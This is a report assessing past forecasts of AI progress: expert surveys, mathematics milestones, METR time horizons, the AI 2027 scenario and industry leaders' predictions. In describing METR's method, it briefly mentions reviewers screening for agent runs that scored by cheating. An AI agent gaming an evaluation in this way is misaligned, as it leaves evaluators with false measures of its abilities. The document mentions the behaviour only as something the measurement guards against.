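In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. This pattern fits a 2015 suggestion by AI Impacts that people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to become experts in it. It also weakens the case for trusting AI experts based on these four questions. They may have known something the superforecasters did not, or they may have had specialists' usual optimism about their field, which happened to be right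 in AI.

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views deserve more weight. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods. With only 38 questions, many of them easy, a person's score is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero even where a real link exists. For now, though, the scores are no reason to prefer one side's long-run views.

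The organisers came close to asking about human-level AI itself with a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

### The AI Impacts surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts ran its second survey of AI researchers in 2022, its third in October 2023 and its fourth in December 2024. The table compares the second and third with the 2016 survey, using the dates by which the averaged probability curves reach 50%.

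| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Years away | Full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059, later corrected to 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Small changes to the code and data cleaning led to the correction to the 2022 date. In the six years to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Within the next fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier.

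The early part of the HLMI forecast changed much less. The date by which the averaged curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 in the 2022 forecast to 2027 in the 2023 forecast. The main change was that respondents in 2023 thought HLMI much more likely to arrive in the 2030s and 2040s. For full automation, the 10% date in 2023 was 2037, later than in 2016, even though the 50% date was earlier.

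AI Impacts published the results of the fourth survey in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The answers were more than a year old by then. Respondents had given them three months after OpenAI released o1, before anyone could see how far reasoning models would go.

### Changed minds or a changed sample

The 2023 survey drew on a wider pool of authors than the 2022 one, which could have changed the forecast date even if no one had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues judged that this had no notable effect, and other results from the survey support that judgement.

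Grace and colleagues' figures on geography put a rough limit on how much the sample could matter. In 2023, they found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If the new venues had raised the share of such people by 30 percentage points, a large change, the average date would have moved by about three years (0.3 × 11). Even replacing every respondent from elsewhere with one educated in Asia would not account for a shift of 13 years. Some other characteristic could matter more, but only if forecasts varied more with it than with geography and the new venues differed greatly from the old ones in it.

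The form of the question does not explain the shift either. Even the fixed-year form, which produces later dates, gave 34 years until HLMI in 2023, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022. For full automation, Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who had to name years and found that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times (*p* = 0.0052). The test is stronger evidence against sampling luck than against a change in the kind of people who responded.

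The low response rate may also have biased the results, since researchers excited by ChatGPT might have been keener to reply. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those invited took part in 2023, compared with 4% in another large survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but they could compare groups only by characteristics such as location or career, which are easier to observe than enthusiasm.

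Most of the shift therefore probably reflects changed opinion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the fourteen months between the surveys, which AI Impacts called eventful, and that news was dramatic enough to explain the change. But respondents seem to have changed their general outlook more than their views of particular abilities. Of the forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average move was just one year. Respondents who had carefully worked out a date for "every task" from their dates for particular tasks would be unlikely to have moved the first date by 13 years and the others by only one.

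They also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. When asked how much their view on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much", 46% said a moderate amount and only 10% said "a lot". Yet their probabilities for 2048 varied widely, which shows that many of them disagreed a great deal.

### The distance to human-level AI

In these surveys, the predicted wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 and then to 24 in 2023. If the wait had stayed the same, as the joke known as Platt's Law has it, the 2023 respondents would have said 2068 instead of 2047.

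Between 2016 and 2022, the time remaining until the forecast date for human-level AI shrank because years passed and the date stayed where it was, as it would if researchers had learned nothing that changed their minds. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because they moved the date earlier. It would be a mistake to extrapolate from that one-year change, which would have put human-level AI in 2025.

A comparison that started with the 2012-13 survey would show the distance to HLMI growing before it shrank, because that survey, which used a looser definition and a different sample, put HLMI about 28 years away. The question about occupations also gives a different history from the question about tasks, with the distance to full automation rising from 122 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022, then falling to 93 in 2023. A crude average of the two questions gives about 84, 90 and 59 years for those surveys.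 This average also contradicts the joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away, but only because of the drop between 2022 and 2023.

Adamczewski's combined date for the 2023 survey is 2073, fifty years after the survey. The HLMI date published by the 2016 team was less than fifty years after theirs. The two figures come from different questions and ways of averaging, so the longer gap doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. Comparing the figures also illustrates how much a headline date depends on the analyst's judgement, which Adamczewski explains is needed both to fit the curves and to combine them.

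The curve fitting matters most for distant dates. People who answered in the fixed-year form usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% date for full automation was 93 years ahead, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the last year they were asked about. A different family of curves could pass through the same three points and reach 50% decades earlier or later. The 50% date for HLMI, 24 years ahead, falls within the range of the questions, so it is a more reliable record of what researchers thought. The survey asked only whether full automation would be feasible, so the two dates can't be reconciled by Sarma and colleagues' description of it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

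### The mathematics forecasts

The largest recorded misses were in mathematics. AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2024. In 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving such a problem by 2050. A year later, Todd reports, the median date was about 2054.

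In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the six that remained, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A large team of AI agents had proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer then checked the proof. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, was proved in November, also with the help of AI.

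The first of these came 21 months after the 2024 survey, about 28 years before its median date. A median date allows for an early arrival, so the gap alone exaggerates the error. If respondents thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years means about 2.3% a year, or 4% over 21 months. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event happen, but forecasters had also thought the Putnam problems, olympiad gold and the early MATH scores unlikely so soon. Together, these events are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, though they may all have had the same cause.

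Other groups did better, but not by much.

- The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that comes to roughly 6% a year. The condition was also easier to meet than that of the AI Impacts survey, since AI only had to help.
- On the question Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance in late 2024. They were predicting who would be first and not when, so someone could give a high number and still expect a long wait.
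- On a question that did ask for a date, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve…?* (2024), the median for a Millennium problem was December 2033 in January 2025. By June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median on Metaculus had moved two years later, to December 2035, and the chance of a solution before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%.

The last of these reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to. Its terms require the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can take years for an important result. Only 17 people had forecast on it, so a few newcomers could easily have moved the median. Still, the median was moving away from the event just before it happened.

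Todd himself had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few public figures to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Some of the error came from judging difficulty by human standards. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house and 22 years for it to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. This ranking matches human difficulty, since far more people can learn to wire a house than can prove a new theorem. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" work, with 91 answers. The Dartmouth organisers had made a similar mistake in 1955, when they assumed that what people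 find easy would be easy to program.

Mathematics is difficult for people but well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can automatically check as many attempted proofs as a developer can afford. Wiring a house is less suited to it, because someone has to do the wiring before anyone can test it. Researchers who answered in 2022 or 2023 had seen language models make elementary mistakes in arithmetic and had not yet seen what training with automatic checking could do.

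Forecasters also appear to have undervalued better methods. Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents to imagine the past decade with only half as much of one input, such as researchers, data or the fall in the price of computation. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and halving algorithmic progress or researchers' effort would have slowed it least. Jared Kaplan attributes more of the progress in recent models to algorithms than to computing. He was describing later years, and the two inputs are hard to separate, but forecasters who thought algorithms mattered less had less reason to expect a new training method to change the pace of progress.

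Todd's explanation of his own errors is useful because he expected faster progress than most and still underestimated it. In early 2025 he could see that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but not whether this would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. That choice was reasonable at the time, but it guaranteed an underestimate if the faster trend held, which it did. Averaging the forecasts of everyone who did the same could not remove the error, because they all erred in the same direction.

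He also misread percentages. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks only as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. On the same scale, the Hypermind forecasts for MATH implied slightly less than one doubling, from 6.9% to 12.7%, while reaching the actual score of 50.3% took nearly three. Counting doublings helps only while scores are low, because they cannot double past 50%, but that is when most forecasters dismiss a benchmark as out of reach.

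Todd's third mistake was about what the benchmarks meant. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. In mathematics the gap proved small, though it may be larger in fields where new ideas are harder to check. Many mathematicians would have shared his expectation, and with some reason, because systems had often done well on earlier benchmarks without being able to do the work those benchmarks were supposed to represent.

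*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the broader claim that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. That is fair, but forecasters have sometimes expected progress too soon. The 2016 respondents expected machines to fold laundry and master Angry Birds sooner than they did, and Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about image classifiers. Forecasters underestimated AI most in mathematics, language and code.

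The mathematics results also cast doubt on how researchers related the milestones to human-level AI. In the 2023 survey, they put a Millennium-type solution at 2050 and HLMI at 2047, which suggests they thought a machine that could solve such a problem could do nearly everything. AI has now solved such problems, so either HLMI is here or very close, or proving famous theorems was a poor indicator of the ability to do work in general. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

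## Forecasts of 2025 and 2026 for AI agents, and the results so far

Most paid work, unlike proving a theorem, is not a single task with a checkable answer. From 2025, forecasters paid more attention to agents, AI systems that work through many steps on a computer with little supervision. The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

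### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on experts' estimates.
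2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent scored by cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to:

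$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h*/4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 1, for example, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

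The human standard is also lower than it may seem. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project.

### The doubling time and the latest values

Forecasters mainly care how fast the horizon grows. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The horizon grows slightly more than threefold a year if it doubles every 210 days, and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

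Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

The November figure comes from a new set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements after the best models had become too capable for the old tasks to measure. METR had warned in May that the old tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

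### Doubts about the measure

The latest horizons are very uncertain because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. An earlier criticism, *How to game the METR plot*, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which companies train their models on anyway.

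Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts and differences between people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

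A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models have been well above 30 minutes since 2025, so their recent doublings represent more progress than some of the earlier ones.

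The 80% horizon adds less information than a separate measurement would, because the 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) points out that an agent can therefore lower its 80% horizon by doing better on very long tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, so it predicts more failures on short tasks.

The most important doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated models' METR horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capability index and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as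 long as Google's. If these estimates are right, a model that can do eight-hour test tasks can do only about 15-minute tasks in OpenAI's real research work at the same success rate.

A gap of this kind is consistent with METR's expectation that horizons vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether the shorter horizon grows as fast as the longer one. If it does, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months at the current rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026. If so, the delay is getting longer, but four months of data from one company can't settle this.

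### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it until 2028. At the time of its first report, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

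The expert groups, which included economists and industry members, rarely differed significantly in their forecasts. The institute compared the groups in pairs on each relevant question and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The large disagreements were between individuals. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

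The first report misstated one of its main results. The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose the "rapid" progress scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, as the closest match to reality in December 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the report described as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The answer is a predicted share of a vote, and it would equal an expert's probability for the scenario only if the expert expected the panel to be unanimous. Similarly, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error in November 2025.

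AI systems have already passed several of the panel's short-term forecasts. The table combines results from the institute with those reported in October 2026 by Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
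|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average for every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
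| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast was better than it looks, because the panellists started from an out-of-date measurement. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the panellists expected it to slightly more than double by December. Claude Mythos Preview already existed when the survey opened, but METR did not publish its figure until 8 May. Forecasters of AI often have this problem because measurements lag behind the models.

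Their longer-range forecast for the same measure may also soon prove too slow. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, Mythos Preview's successors would reach eight hours in about five months. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026. In October he thought this was on track.

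The panel also forecast AI's performance on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts of when AI would beat the human score as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI had probably matched the superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters, who knew the most about forecasting, gave the date closest to this result.

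### Why the panel's dates for AGI are still distant

In the same spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when AGI would arrive. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panellists. Both groups thought this 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures come to a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

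These dates seem to conflict with the table above, but whether they do depends on how a forecaster corrects for a miss. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it had almost reached that score by September 2026. A forecaster who thinks that an expected delay simply didn't happen might bring the date for AGI forward by the same four years or so, from 2050 to 2046. One who concludes that AI is progressing four or five times as fast as expected would divide the whole 24-year wait by that factor and arrive at the early 2030s. The panel's dates make sense only if scores like these are a poor guide to the pace of progress towards AGI.

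Many forecasters with late dates believe this. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. He disagrees with Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, mainly about how informative benchmarks are, not how fast scores will rise. Another reason for a late date is the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every primarily non-physical occupation. A few occupations that are hard to automate could therefore delay AGI for years after AI had mastered programming.

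The evidence from late 2026 partly supports this view. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

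Customers spent more on AI than forecasters expected, which is harder for the sceptics to explain if high scores meant little in practice. Revenue does not prove general ability, since companies may pay a great deal for an excellent programming tool. But the panel underestimated revenue, a measure of usefulness, as well as benchmark scores, which is a reason to think its AGI dates are somewhat too late. The panellists gave those dates before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and some may have changed their minds since.

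### *AI 2027* and its authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Many readers took it as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a post in which the team said it had never been confident of that date. The scenario used the most likely year for AGI, which was earlier than the team's median dates.

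A forecast's most likely year can be well before its median if the forecast has a long tail of late dates. One example is the forecast Lifland made in August 2026 for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. He gave this a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. He therefore put 40% of the probability in the 31 months before the median and another 40% in the 40 years after it. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for a slightly stronger milestone was 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028.

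During 2025 the authors moved their dates later, as did other forecasters who had expected very fast progress. Greenblatt, who is not one of the authors, had thought there were good arguments that large-scale reinforcement learning might bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. Progress was faster than the historical rate, but there was no big jump.

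The authors moved back towards earlier dates in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the change in April mainly to new METR results. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This second change, which he based on judgement rather than measurement, alone removes about one and a half doublings, or six months, from his forecast.

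Even so, Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 depends on the 80% horizon doubling faster and faster. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April and would have to double more than ten times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take until the autumn of 2029.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that this is a serious weakness, because people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up and nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In August they added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

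$$\text{months to go}=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift *u* of 2, a doubling time *d* of five months and an uplift *U* of 20 for an Automated Coder. The fraction is then 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to reach. This gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

The current uplift is the weakest of the three numbers. METR's study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 in an April 2026 survey, which may well be too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

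Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people guessed the inputs for all three. They said they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. From August, their forecasts were also conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible, which some of the forecasters had not assumed before. They moved their dates earlier again in November.

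The team also compares the pace of events with the scenario's. At a pace of 50%, a change that takes one month in the scenario takes two in reality. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 65% in February, and the team's August estimate was 70% to 90%. The result depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, grouping them into categories gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team also dropped some older predictions for the August estimate.

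Individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the biggest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the speed-up of AI research was far behind schedule, partly because the AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start. This miss is more serious than most because the speed-up drives the scenario's rapid progress in 2027. The team also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. It considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest error.

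### Predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. They know about unreleased models, but they also benefit if investors and customers expect rapid progress.

| Person | Date | Prediction | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | December 2024 | AI will probably surpass any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Missed |
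| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Late |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | August 2025 | Something that can reasonably be called AGI, maybe in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

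Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the end of his six-month window. If he meant all code, not just Anthropic's, one AI company's figure doesn't show that the prediction has come true even now. The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of an engineer's job it can do, because Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work.

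Musk's prediction was clearly wrong. No AI system at the end of 2025 could match every person at everything, and agents still failed at many routine office tasks. He had called the outcome only "increasingly likely", so the miss counts less against him than a failed firm prediction would. In the same statement, he put the chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%, which would receive the worst possible Brier score if it is wrong.

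AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so this score is not a fair measure of company leaders' forecasts in general. It marks as missed Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025, but that verdict is debatable because it depends on what he meant by "join the workforce". By early February 2026, customers were paying for Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year.

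### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI's recent progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen months.

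Amodei's prediction about code barely fits Todd's rule, since September 2026 is 18 months after he made it. But Todd devised the rule after seeing the results, and a range that wide is easy to satisfy. The rule also doesn't help us judge Musk's prediction, which was for a year ahead and concerned general intelligence rather than a product or a measurable share of work.

Todd's choice of questions also affects his conclusion. Many of them concern mathematics and programming, so several misses in the same direction are not independent evidence. If he had included more questions like those on GDP and employment, which most forecasters got right, his conclusion would have been less one-sided.

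A survey by the AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. It is a useful check because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the outcomes.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
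| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so they did not consistently underestimate AI. By the time some of them answered, OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Their FrontierMath forecast was far better than the expert panel's, despite being made earlier. In the second half of 2025, most panellists still expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026.

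The difference probably comes from who took part. Most of the AI Digest's forecasters were early in their careers, had found the survey through its newsletter or social media, and followed AI closely. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Todd's "almost everyone" is too broad, because people who already expected fast progress predicted the 2025 benchmarks fairly well.

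Even they badly underestimated revenue, which was nearly twice their forecast, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure, from August 2024. If they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue tripled each year, the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would still have predicted only $19 billion. Revenue also exceeded the forecast in *AI 2027* more clearly than any other measure did, so the evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's commercial growth is stronger than the evidence that they all underestimated its test scores.

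Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, made a forecast that also supports Todd's view, though it was not part of his comparison. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. November's figure of about a working week is close to the top of her range, though the new test tasks make the comparison inexact.

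Todd's ranking is most reliable for the panel's experts, superforecasters and public, because they answered the same questions. Company leaders mostly made their predictions in interviews and posts, choosing the subject and the date themselves. The order of the panel's groups may not last, because in spring 2026 the superforecasters gave earlier median dates than the experts for the eight-hour horizon and for AGI.

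## Whether AI at the end of 2026 meets the definitions of human level

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, OpenAI had just presented GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. A forecast with a median date of 2050 was 24 years too late if Huang is right, but can't be judged yet if he is wrong.

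Huang did not say what he meant by AGI. Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. KPRC AM 950's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed the claim. The four survey definitions are specific enough to check, at least in part.

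### The four definitions, clause by clause

The table runs from the weakest definition to the strictest.

| Clause | HLMI, 2012-13 survey | AGI, expert panel | Full automation of labour | HLMI, AI Impacts surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Not measured | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Human standard | Met at many desk tasks | Met on well-defined problems | Met on well-defined problems | Met on well-defined problems |
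| Cost | No condition | Met where tested | Met for some desk tasks | Met for some desk tasks |
| Physical work | Not met | Excluded | Not met | Not met |
| Working alone | Not met for whole jobs | Met for some long tasks | Not met | Not met |

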